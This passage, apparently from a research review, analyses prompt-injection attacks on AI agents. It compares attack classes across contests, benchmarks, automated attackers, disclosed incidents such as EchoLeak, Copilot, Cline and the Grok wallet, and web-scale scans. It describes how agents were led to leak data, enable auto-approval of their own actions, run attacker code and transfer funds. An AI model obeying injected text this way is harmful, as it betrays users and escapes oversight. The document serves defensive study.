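Damianakis and Psounis measured how common each kind of attack was among the contestants. They had a language model label a random sample of 4,000 LLMail-Inject attacks with PIAtlas's classes, and compared them with 4,663 attack templates from 13 existing benchmarks. To check the model's labels, one of the researchers labelled 300 of the texts without seeing them, and the two sets of labels agreed closely.

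The benchmark average depends heavily on Agent Security Bench, which supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates. Essentially none of those 2,000 use social engineering. The middle column below excludes them, with percentages calculated from the published figures.

| PIAtlas class | Kind | All benchmarks | Without Agent Security Bench | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing | Format | 35% | about 32% | 76% |
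| Obfuscation | Format | 5% | about 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering | Persuasion | 29% | about 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | Persuasion | 14% | about 24% | 4% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers facing a live defence favour structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering, and that the benchmarks contain too little of all three. For the two format classes, the conclusion holds up well when Agent Security Bench is excluded. For social engineering, excluding it removes most of the difference, since the rise from the benchmarks to the contest is then from about 52% to 67% instead of from 29% to 67%. Scenario framing was rarer in the contest than in the benchmarks, with or without Agent Security Bench. The contest is therefore better evidence that attackers under pressure turn to format than that they turn to persuasion.

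Contestants also combined more classes than the benchmark templates do. Adding up the percentages for all six classes gives an average of about 3.3 classes per attack in LLMail-Inject and 1.9 per benchmark template. Structural spoofing appears in 76% of the LLMail-Inject attacks and social engineering in 67%, so at least 43% must contain both, compared with about 9% of the benchmark templates.

All of this describes what people tried, and most of it failed. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second contest in the collection achieved their goal. A class of attack could be common because it worked, because participants expected it to work, or because a few teams made thousands of variations on one idea. Finding out which classes were effective would require comparing each class's share of the successful submissions with its share of the failed ones, for each model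 and defence.

The defences probably explain much of the obfuscation. Obfuscation is most useful when a filter checks the text before it reaches the model, as several of the LLMail-Inject defences do. In the Arena, which had no filters, attackers encoded or obfuscated their text in only about 9% of attempts. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because PIAtlas's class also includes rewording and instructions written as code, but the gap is large enough to suggest that how often attackers use obfuscation depends on the defences they face.

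### What the benchmarks leave out

Damianakis and Psounis also found that the benchmarks researchers commonly use to test agent defences cover only two to four of the six classes. All of these benchmarks include structural spoofing, but their coverage of persuasion varies widely.

| Benchmark | Templates | Structural spoofing | Social engineering | Scenario framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
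| InjecAgent | 105 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 94% | 89% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 82% | 64% | 0% |

InjecAgent's own attacks test whether a defence can stop plain commands and some forged formats, but they don't include persuasion. AgentDojo includes social engineering, but at least 83% of its templates combine it with structural spoofing. A defence could stop those templates by recognising only the forged part, and the result would look like resistance to persuasion.

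None of the four benchmarks contains scenario framing, even though the Arena's most widely successful template relied on it. Other collections do, including BrowseSafe, a set of attacks on browser agents in which 51% of templates use scenario framing and 82% use social engineering. Results on BrowseSafe and InjecAgent could therefore differ because the two contain different kinds of attack, even if the same model and defence were tested on both.

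### What automated attackers converge on

Software can also write injections and revise them until one works. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, compared several such attackers and labelled the successful injections by class. Their own attacker, AutoPI, is designed to try all six classes. On AgentDojo, it found at least one working injection from every class against Qwen3.6-35B and from five classes against Claude Haiku 5.5.

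Both format and persuasion can therefore still work on 2026 models, but Haiku 5.5 was much harder to attack. AutoPI broke only six of its 97 scenarios, and AgentDojo's standard template alone broke four of them. So few successes show only that each of the five classes can work at least once.

The study gives no success rates by class. AutoPI stopped at its first success in a scenario and tried most kinds of structural spoofing early and obfuscation late, so it often never tried obfuscation. Some techniques did fail consistently. Emotional appeals, for example, never succeeded for AutoPI when it tried every technique against Qwen, though they did for one of the other attackers. They also had the lowest success rate in the Arena.

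The other attackers were designed only to succeed as often as possible, so their techniques give some idea of what works. The most successful was Climbing the Hill, which its developers had trained against OpenAI models up to GPT-5.6 Terra. It broke 84% of the AgentDojo scenarios on Qwen with the same computing budget as AutoPI. More than 99% of its successful injections included a claim to some authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent was obliged to comply. PIMiner, another attacker, obfuscated the instruction in most of its successes by writing it as data or code.

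The near-universal authority claims suggest that persuasion is useful to a strong attacker, but they don't show that it was essential, because too few injections lacked such a claim to allow a comparison. Climbing the Hill's successful injections usually combined several techniques and had a median length of 219 words. AutoPI's were much shorter, with a median of 31 words when it tried the techniques one by one, so an attack doesn't always need a long argument.

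In a more direct test of format, cited in the AutoPI study, Google DeepMind gave an automated attacker 150 attempts at each of a set of tool-use scenarios. The attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of the scenarios when it could use any technique, and in 64% when it could use only turn injection, a form of structural spoofing. Given a free choice, the attacker evidently failed to find its best technique, so the 40% result made the model look safer than it was.

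This is stronger evidence for format than the contest rankings, because the model, the scenarios and the number of attempts stayed the same. It shows that one kind of forged format can beat a general search, though a persuasion-only attacker might also have beaten that search. Testing a persuasion-only attacker on the same scenarios, with the same 150 attempts, would give a much fairer comparison than any contest has so far.

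## Reported incidents and disclosed flaws

Reports of attacks on commercial products show what an injection can do when the inbox, source code or money is real. Contest results show how often injections succeed, but contest agents work with invented accounts. Reported attacks are harder to count than contest successes, because people use "incident" for both researchers' demonstrations on test accounts and actual thefts.

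Twenty publicly reported cases from 2024 to 2026 fall into four groups, depending on how close they came to harming someone.

| Group | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with victims | Unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline; theft from Grok's crypto wallet | 2 |
| Attempted attack, stopped before any harm | Instruction file planted on a customer's computer | 1 |
| Flaw confirmed by the vendor, no reported victims | EchoLeak; GitHub Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773; Perplexity's Comet browser; two email attacks on OpenAI's agents | 5 |
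| Other demonstrations by researchers | Ten more incidents in PIAtlas; an encrypted web page that misled Grok; a software error that misled Claude Code | 12 |

Thirteen of these cases come from Damianakis and Psounis, who credit each one to a researcher or a security company. They describe three as confirmed by the vendor: EchoLeak, the GitHub Copilot flaw and Comet. Vendors probably confirmed some of the other ten too, so the count of five vendor-confirmed cases is a minimum. The count of two attacks with victims is also a minimum, because thieves and embarrassed companies have little reason to publish.

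### Classifying thirteen disclosed attacks

Damianakis and Psounis read the original disclosure of each incident and labelled the attack text with PIAtlas's classes. They recorded separately how the text reached the agent and how the attacker hid it.

| Incident | Disclosed | Format | Persuasion | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Aug 2024 | Fake error message | – | Public channel |
| Claude computer use | Oct 2024 | Encoded command | False claim of a test environment | PDF |
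| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Jun 2025 | – | Compliance pretext | Email |
| Perplexity Comet | Aug 2025 | – | – | Reddit post, behind a spoiler tag |
| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Aug 2025 | Invisible characters (variant only) | – | Comment in source code |
| CamoLeak (GitHub Copilot Chat) | Oct 2025 | – | – | Hidden comment in a proposed code change |
| ChatGPT Atlas, address bar | Oct 2025 | Command disguised as a web address | – | Browser's address bar |
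| ChatGPT Atlas, page text | Oct 2025 | – | – | Visible text on a web page |
| Claude file upload | Oct 2025 | Fake skill file (variant only) | – | Document the user asked about |
| OpenClaw | Feb 2026 | Forged user turn and reasoning | – | Web page |
| RoguePilot (GitHub Copilot) | Feb 2026 | – | – | Hidden comment in a GitHub issue |
| Claudy Day (claude.ai) | Mar 2026 | Command inside page markup | Supposed learning exercise | Link that fills in the chat box |
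| Comment and Control (three coding agents) | Apr 2026 | Fake delimiter | Claim of a safe environment | GitHub titles, comments and issues |

All thirteen incidents contain a direct instruction. Structural spoofing appears in five; social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion appear in two each; and obfuscation appears in one. Counting documented variants of the attacks raises structural spoofing to six and obfuscation to two. No incident needed more than three classes.

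Six of the thirteen used format and four used persuasion, including three that used both. Three used only format, and one, EchoLeak, used only persuasion. The other six used neither. Four of those six were plain commands in their original form, and CamoLeak and RoguePilot also specified what the agent's output should look like.

Commercial agents have followed plainly worded instructions from strangers. Damianakis and Psounis warn that many of these attacks depended on how the instruction was delivered, such as in a comment that people don't see, or on an image link that carries data out. In the Comet case, an ordinary instruction behind a spoiler tag was enough to take over an account. In a follow-up, researchers hid faint text in an image, and the agent read it from a screenshot. Claudy Day used a link that added text to the user's message without showing it in the chat box, but one of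 the attacks on Atlas, OpenAI's browser, didn't hide anything.

An attacker can deliver either a format-level or a persuasion-level injection through the same spoiler tag or link, so most of these incidents are weak evidence about which is more dangerous. They are good evidence, though, that agents read a lot of text their users never see.

The number of plain commands probably also reflects how researchers work. One success proves that a flaw exists, so a researcher who succeeds with a plain command has no reason to add a forged tag or a cover story. The contestants in LLMail-Inject had to get past a defence. Of their sampled attacks, 76% used structural spoofing and 67% used social engineering, compared with 38% and 15% of the incidents.

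If so, researchers should need more elaborate wording as vendors train models to resist plain commands. The disclosure dates fit this, but there are very few of them. Of the nine incidents first disclosed in 2024 or 2025, three used format and two used persuasion. The counts were the same for the four incidents from 2026, so both kinds made up a larger share, and format's share grew slightly more.

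### EchoLeak, Slack AI and GitHub Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that can draw on its user's email. In June 2025, Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which let an attacker steal private data just by sending the user an email. The assistant retrieved the email by itself, followed the instructions in it and embedded an image in its reply. Loading the image sent the data out through an address that Microsoft's software trusted, without the user clicking on anything.

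The email's wording helped it get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise injections. It presented its instructions as routine steps for the human reader and never mentioned AI. A forged role tag would have been more conspicuous. However, PIAtlas treats this disguise as a way of phrasing the instruction. It counts EchoLeak as social engineering because of a different line, which asked the assistant not to mention the email "for compliance" reasons. That pretext helped conceal the attack but gave the assistant no reason to leak the data, so EchoLeak is better evidence that ordinary prose evades filters than that arguments persuade models.

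The Slack AI case is closer to a format-level attack. Slack's assistant answered questions from the messages it could find, including those in public channels. In August 2024, PromptArmor showed that an attacker could post a fake system error in a public channel, with a link for logging in again that carried private data to the attacker. For the attack to work, the assistant had to repeat the error and the user had to believe it. To the user, it was an ordinary phishing message that seemed to come from a trusted assistant.

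Among these cases, the exploit for GitHub Copilot's flaw (CVE-2025-53773) used the simplest wording and had the worst outcome. Copilot can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and it normally asks for approval. Johann Rehberger put a plain instruction in a source code comment, and the agent switched on a setting that approved its later actions automatically. An attacker could then run code on the machine. A variant wrote the instruction in invisible characters, which would hide it from a programmer reading the comments but weren't needed to fool the agent.

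Microsoft has since patched both of its flaws. In all three cases, the damage depended on what the agent could do (load an image, show a link or change its own settings). Removing that ability would not have required predicting how the next attacker would word the request.

### Demonstrations from 2026

Some of the 2026 demonstrations used techniques that earlier experiments had tested only on benchmarks. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers with full access to the system. HiddenLayer built a web page that imitated OpenClaw's control markers to forge a user message and some of the agent's reasoning. The agent then ran a command that installed lasting instructions for it to follow, which gave the attacker lasting control of it. The attack combined the forged turns of ChatInject with the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues studied. HiddenLayer did not test a plain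 command for comparison, but on benchmarks forged turns and forged reasoning each succeeded much more often than plain commands.

The Comment and Control attack succeeded against three coding agents, from GitHub, Anthropic and Google. Guan and colleagues varied the wording, using a direct instruction that broke out of the quotation marks around a title, a fake delimiter that labelled the attacker's text as trusted, and a plain instruction in a hidden comment. The version for GitHub's agent got past three runtime defences and stole its access token. Researchers who are free to choose their method evidently still mix forged formats, false claims and plain commands, depending on the target.

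SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a purely format-level attack on xAI's assistant, Grok. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, put encrypted instructions on a web page along with the means to decrypt them. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Grok decrypted the instructions and sent the user's personal data to an outside address. A filter that scans the page finds only scrambled text, because it doesn't decrypt the instructions as the model later does. Grok's developers had known about the flaw since June, and the attack still worked in late August.

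In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, models rarely followed hidden instructions without a hint in the system prompt. Utevsky's attack supplied the hint on the web page itself, which makes this result more worrying. SC Media gives no success rate, so the two results can't be compared directly.

In *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, Udinmwen (2026) reports another demonstration, this one without forged markers or encryption. Researchers prepared a code repository that contained no malicious code. Setting it up produced an error, and while trying to fix that error, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the researchers' hidden attack, which gave them remote control of the computer. This attack is closest to persuasion, because a false situation made a harmful step look like part of the job. The believable workplaces in DTap worked in much the same way. As with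 agent data injection, training an agent to distrust commands in tool results may not help much here.

### Attacks on real targets

The best-documented attack with victims began with Cline, an open-source coding tool with about five million installations. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to sort issues, the public problem reports that users file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the issue's title went directly into the agent's prompt. The agent could run shell commands.

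In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), described how an outsider could use an issue title to gain the ability to publish official Cline releases. Code that the agent ran could replace stored files that another automated job reused every night. That job held the tokens for publishing Cline, and the tokens for test releases were as powerful as those for real releases.

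Khan tried the first step on a copy of Cline's repository, and the agent ran his code in every attempt. His title imitated a tool error and told the agent that it needed to install software before continuing. The fake error makes this a format-level injection, but it is also persuasion-level because the text gives a practical reason to comply. He had no need to test a plain command, which might also have worked because the title was inside the agent's own prompt.

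Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, without success. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day. It also tried to replace its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong one without realising. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records that on 17 February an unauthorised party used a compromised token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer.

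The altered version was available for about eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). One person or automated system may account for several of those downloads. The damage was much smaller than it could have been because OpenClaw is legitimate software. Someone with the same token could have published a program that stole passwords.

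The attacker probably got this token through an injection, though this is not certain. Khan noticed failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that matched the technique he had described, and he presumes that the attacker exploited the same flaw. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attacker's first access to a GitHub issue with an injection in its title. The attacker may have worded the injection differently from Khan, so the classification as format plus persuasion is certain only for Khan's test.

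Cline fixed the problem with steps that don't depend on recognising an injection. It removed the agent, stopped release jobs from reusing stored files and, after the unauthorised release, revoked the right token.

The other case with victims is a theft on 4 May 2026. Bankr, a crypto trading service that operates on the social network X, automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it, including Grok's. An attacker sent Grok a message in Morse code, and Grok and Bankr's bot together transferred 3 billion DRB tokens out of Grok's wallet. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000. About 80% of the money later came back and the rest was in dispute, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

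Morse code is obfuscation, so this was a format-level attack. But nobody reports having tried the same request in plain English, and the code may have contributed little. The permissions clearly mattered. Bankr's founder said Grok's X account alone controlled the wallet, so text from a chatbot could move money. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* adds that a membership token in the wallet had expanded what the wallet was allowed to transfer. A limit on transfers would have reduced the loss however the attacker had phrased the message.

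A third attack on a real target failed. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a report from Forever Security, which found a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder in October 2026. Coding agents look for files with that name and treat the contents as project instructions. The planted file contained an instruction to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it couldn't determine how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code.

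The planted file contained a direct order, and its name gave the order authority. PIAtlas classifies a document disguised as a skill file, which agents also take instructions from, as structural spoofing, and the planted file seems to belong in the same class. If Cline's attacker wrote something like Khan's title, all three attacks on real targets used format, and only the one on Cline also gave the agent a reason. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially when one classification is uncertain, but they are the only ones in which someone other than a researcher probably chose the words.

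### OpenAI's claim about social engineering

OpenAI, which can see far more attacks than the public can, has described a different trend. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that the most effective real attacks "increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple prompt overrides". Early attackers could add a direct order to a Wikipedia article, and models would often follow it. Shadwell and Spânu argue that attackers added social engineering as models improved.

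In 2025, outside researchers reported to OpenAI an injection email that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Its list of ordinary tasks included a request to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to what was described as a compliance system. The email also included a claim that the assistant was fully authorised to do this. It worked on ChatGPT in 50% of tests.

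The 50% figure comes from a single user request, which asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about the new employee process. That request comes close to asking the agent to act on such an email. In Korgul and colleagues' tests, tailoring an injection to the user's task generally made it more effective, so the email's match with the request may explain much of the 50%. OpenAI doesn't report the number of tests or the result for a plain command in the same email. Without that comparison, the example shows that a persuasive email can work on a commercial product, but not how much the persuasion added.

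OpenAI bases its general claim that attackers have moved from plain commands to cover stories on what it calls its experience, without giving counts, dates or a definition of social engineering. The claim also compares persuasion only with plain commands, not with forged role tags or fake tool results. Even if the claim is correct, forged formats could still be more effective than either.

PIAtlas's incidents give the claim little support. Two of the thirteen used social engineering, and four used persuasion of any sort. The Claude file upload attack presented its instruction as a routine step, as EchoLeak did. PIAtlas doesn't class the Claude attack as social engineering, but many people would. Counting it brings persuasion to five incidents, still fewer than the six that used format, or eight with the variants. Both incidents involving an OpenAI product are from October 2025, and neither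 used persuasion. One was a visible plain command, and the other disguised a command as a web address so that the browser would treat it as the user's own request.

The incident counts don't refute OpenAI's claim either. The claim is about which attacks are most effective, while the counts cover how often each technique appears in attacks that researchers chose to publish. A technique that appears in only two of thirteen incidents could still have the highest success rate. Calculating success rates requires data on both failed and successful attacks, and neither source reports both. OpenAI does add that most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and that it has built a check on outgoing data for the rest.

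Selection also affects which attacks OpenAI sees. Developers train models to resist plain overrides, so the attacks that still succeed will look different from overrides, and many will be persuasive prose. If a company had trained its models mainly against persuasion, the most effective attacks on them might increasingly resemble forged system messages. Edelman and colleagues' role-spoofing attack, which got GPT-5.4 to carry out malicious requests almost as often as the real user could, suggests that strong format-level attacks on OpenAI's models exist. Attackers may not be using them yet, or OpenAI's products may block them before they reach the model.

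### Whether agents fall for scams as people do

In a December 2025 post about Atlas, OpenAI said that injection, like online scams and social engineering, might never be fully solved. The post described an attack that OpenAI's own automated attacker had discovered. A user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a malicious email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI said that after an update the agent noticed the injection and asked the user what to do.

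The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, which companies can train people to resist, while injections exploit the design of language models, which can't reliably tell a user's instructions from anyone else's. Only the developer can fix that, so in The Decoder's view the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that agents are excusable for falling for scams because people do.

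Ye and colleagues' experiments support the technical half of this objection. Forged reasoning worked about as well with absurd justifications as with plausible ones, whereas a human scam victim would normally need a more convincing story. But reasons do sometimes matter to models, as they did in Boots's experiment with the earlier agreement, where nothing disguised who was speaking. An agent can fail by misjudging who wrote a text, by accepting a bad reason, or both, and the comparison with scams fits only the second failure.

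The complaint about responsibility applies less well to what OpenAI wrote in March, which compares an agent to a customer service worker whom some customers will deceive. The employer limits the refunds the worker can give so that one successful lie doesn't cost much. This puts the burden on whoever builds the system, as The Decoder wants. The comparison is useful for deciding how much power to give an agent, even if models and people are deceived for different reasons.

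### What gets disclosed

Several biases affect which attacks become public, and they don't all favour the same kind. Researchers and vendors report flaws that someone can fix. A fake error that leads to a stolen token is a clear, fixable flaw, and it may get a CVE number, the standard label for a known vulnerability. A polite email that persuades an agent half the time is harder to file as a bug, so vulnerability lists probably underrepresent persuasion.

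Victims may also be less likely to notice persuasion attacks, which disrupted users' own tasks less than forged tags did in the ChatInject experiments. Strange markup or a message in Morse code is easy to recognise as an attack once somebody looks at the logs, and is more newsworthy.

Damianakis and Psounis say their list of thirteen incidents is small and biased towards systems connected to tools. Four of the incidents involve coding agents, which often read text that strangers can post in public, and researchers can easily reproduce these attacks. Attacks on a company's private email assistant are much less visible from outside, and an office is where a false memo or a claim of authority would be most natural. None of the public incidents resembles the planted memos and false instructions that worked in DTap's simulated law firm, possibly because such attacks are rare or because law firms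 don't announce them.

Some companies disclose an attack without saying whether it involved injection. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* goes through the crypto exchange's report on the theft of $6.34 billion in October 2026. The thieves got into one engineer's computer through a fake job interview, then used an internal AI tool to help take over two other engineers' machines. Binance doesn't explain how they used the tool. If they injected instructions into it, this would be by far the most expensive injection on record. But they may just have used the engineer's access to it, so the theft shouldn't be counted as an injection attack.

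Other attacks on agents involve no injected text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a way for one browser extension to forge a click that made Claude's extension read the user's email and documents. The attack worked because the extension's ordinary code didn't check whether the click was real. Counting it as a format-level injection would overstate the evidence that forged formats are dangerous to models.

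Most of the public record also predates criminal interest in prompt injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing their own injection tools. A month earlier, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described websites with hidden text that pushes agents into making crypto payments. Criminals and researchers may well prefer different techniques, because a criminal wants to succeed repeatedly and cheaply, whereas a researcher needs only one success that nobody has published before.

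OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft could resolve much of this uncertainty from their own logs. For each kind of attack on a given product, they could publish the number of attempts, the share that changed what the agent did, and the share that also got past the product's other defences. They could do this without revealing the text of any attack. OpenAI's March statement may well summarise figures like these, but without them outsiders can't tell whether it describes attackers in general or only the attacks that get past OpenAI's training.

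## Injections found on the open web and in live traffic

People without access to OpenAI's logs can still search the public web for planted instructions. Damianakis and Psounis cite one search that found more than 12,000 injections among 1.2 billion web addresses, and another in which Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections over three months. Security companies have also published what their own systems detect. These sources are useful mainly for estimating how often attackers try each kind of injection, and are much weaker evidence of whether any agent obeyed or anyone lost money.

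### The scan of 1.2 billion addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They compiled these phrases mostly by rewording known attacks, and searched both the pages and the HTTP headers that servers send with them. They reviewed the matches in groups of similar ones to remove pages that only discussed injections. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, found on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

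The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The table covers all 15,387 injections. The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several aims.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
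| Expose automated visitors, for example by making them include a given word | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The share of injections that count as malicious depends on the definition. Khodayari and colleagues count disruption, promotion and data theft as offensive, which would make at least 58% of the injections malicious. But most of the disruptive ones are requests for things like random numbers, and could be pranks or protests against companies that collect web pages for AI. Only 157 injections contained destructive commands, such as orders to delete files or databases. These and the 13 attempts at data theft make up about 1% of the total.

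Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Another 18% were in material that sites host for others, such as job adverts, and under 2% were in users' comments. A stranger's comment on a site that an agent has reason to trust poses a greater risk than text from the site's own operator, but the scan found few injections of that kind.

A large number of injections can reflect one person's idea rather than a trend. One template, which tells the AI to send its user to a particular website, appeared 1,262 times, always on the same site. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of all the injections. About two-thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had an injection then.

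### What a phrase search can find

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found directly order the model to abandon its task, and they conclude that the people who write injections rely on replacing instructions rather than on subtle persuasion. But many of the phrases used to search for injections were commands to ignore earlier instructions, so the method partly guarantees this result. A page that explains why an agent should pay an invoice might contain none of the 3,963 phrases, and the scan would then miss it.

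The scan did find some persuasion. Between 11% and 23% of injections used what the researchers call authority pressure, and 1–4% used role-play, according to the study's labels for secondary techniques. These are ranges because the published counts include injections with several aims more than once. Even these figures may be low, since the study records no authority pressure in any of the 542 injections that demand citation. One template, used on 540 pages of a single site, describes the page as the authoritative source on its subject, which would probably count as social engineering under PIAtlas.

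None of the study's eight technique labels covers forged role tags, so its data can't show whether format or persuasion attacks are more common. Khodayari and colleagues also acknowledge they may have missed injections that were encoded or written in languages other than English, so the scan probably undercounts both relative to plain commands.

Phrase searches also overcount, because people who write about injections use the same phrases as people who plant them. More than half of the Common Crawl matches were false alarms. Google had the same problem in its own scan, where most initial detections were in research papers, blog posts and security articles. Human reviewers can remove these false alarms, but they can't recover injections the search missed.

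The resulting bias could be large. Suppose the web contains 1,000 plain commands and 1,000 persuasive injections, and a phrase search finds 90% of the commands but only 5% of the persuasive injections. The search would return 900 commands and 50 persuasive injections, so persuasion would appear to account for about 5% of injections instead of half.

Google's second step may add to this bias. After the phrase search, its Gemini model judged whether the suspicious text belonged to the page's narrative or looked out of place. A forged marker or an abrupt order usually looks out of place, but a pretext written to fit the page may not. Tailored text usually worked better in TRAP, so a scan like this could miss some of the most effective attacks.

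### Google's 32% rise

Google scanned several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2–3 billion pages, and published its findings in April 2026. It sorted most of the injections it found into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search manipulation, attempts to keep AI agents away, data theft, and destruction. Data theft and destruction make up its malicious category, which grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

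Google gives no counts, so the increase could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also doesn't say what share of injections were malicious, pranks or search manipulation, or how many used each technique. Common Crawl's editions vary in size, so if Google compared raw totals, some of the growth could come from a larger crawl.

Among the malicious pages, Google found few attempts at data theft, and they were less sophisticated than attacks that researchers had published in 2025. Khodayari and colleagues also found that data theft was very rare. Most of the destructive injections Google found seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners. But neither scan covers private email, company documents or most social media, where an attacker can choose a particular victim.

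### Unit 42's "social engineering" figure

In *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the injections it had detected as social engineering, which seems to contradict the scans. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against malicious web pages.

| Unit 42's category | Share | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 85.2% | Persuasion, plain commands and some forged tags |
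| JSON or syntax injection | 7.0% | Format |
| Several languages | 2.1% | Format |
| Garbled text | 1.8% | Format |
| Command split across parts of a page | 1.8% | Delivery, if the model receives it rejoined |

Unit 42's scheme has no category for plain commands and labels them social engineering. All twelve of its detailed examples carry that label, but about half just give an order, such as to delete a database, send $5,000 through PayPal or print one word five million times. Another forges a marker for an administrator's session, which is a format-level attack. Only two clearly depend on persuasion. A betting site presents itself as the only trusted source, and a shoe shop tells the agent it must buy immediately to avoid failing a test.

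The 85.2% figure is therefore closer to the share of injections that used no encoding or special syntax than to the share that used persuasion. It can't support OpenAI's claim that effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, despite the similar wording.

Unit 42 separately records how injections were delivered. About 38% were in visible text, and most of the others were hidden by the page's styling or inside its code. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed that only 236 of their 15,387 injections were visible, partly because they also searched headers and other material that browsers don't display. Two collections that differ this much probably contain different kinds of attack, so their other percentages aren't directly comparable either.

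The most common aim in Unit 42's data was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 gives no sample size. It rates severity by what the attacker wants, because it has little information about which attacks work. A one-line comment telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical. Google saw similar pages and considered the attacks unlikely to succeed.

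One of Unit 42's cases looks like the work of a determined attacker. A page advertising military-style glasses with a fake discount contained 24 injections meant to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Some claimed that a compliance team had already checked the ad. Others used encoded text, lookalike letters, several languages or forged data fields with an approval already filled in. The scammer expected a reviewer to inspect the page and combined format-level and persuasion-level attacks, as many LLMail-Inject contestants did. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad reviewer.

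Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more pages, which Forcepoint, another security company, found using four common trigger phrases. Two forge system tags, one falsely invokes a copyright owner's wishes, and several give plain commands. The page requesting $5,000 also appears in Unit 42's report. Sewani considers it a ready-to-use weapon because it specifies the exact amount and steps. That may be right, but a joke could be just as specific.

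### Whether agents obey

Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 of the injections they had found, asking each model to summarise the pages. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small open-weight models followed it in 4.2% of runs and commercial models in 0.6%. The rate was highest (3.9%) when the models received only a page's text, without the code showing that the instruction was hidden. Some of the lower rates on full page code reflect runs that failed because the page was too long.

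This is the best available estimate of how well ordinary web injections work, and it is far below the rates that researchers achieve with attacks designed for a particular model. But the test used each distinct wording once, regardless of how many pages it appeared on, and the models had no tools. It measured whether injections changed a summary, so it doesn't show how often they would make an agent take an action such as sending money.

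Zscaler, which also sells web security, tested an agent that could make payments. Mascellino's July 2026 report on scam sites drew on this research. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. In hidden text, the attacker told agents that an error could be fixed only by buying a $3 licence, and gave them a card payment link and a cryptocurrency wallet. This is persuasion, since the payment appears to be a routine step in the user's programming task. The attacker also put the claim in the page's structured metadata, which some agents may trust more than ordinary text.

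Four of the 26 models made the payment: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In a second campaign, a copy of the cryptocurrency site DeBank combined an order to ignore earlier instructions with false claims to be the official site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the copy as genuine in one version of the test, but no model did when it could also see the real site. Zscaler didn't compare either page with a version that had a plain command and no cover story, so the tests don't show how much the persuasion helped.

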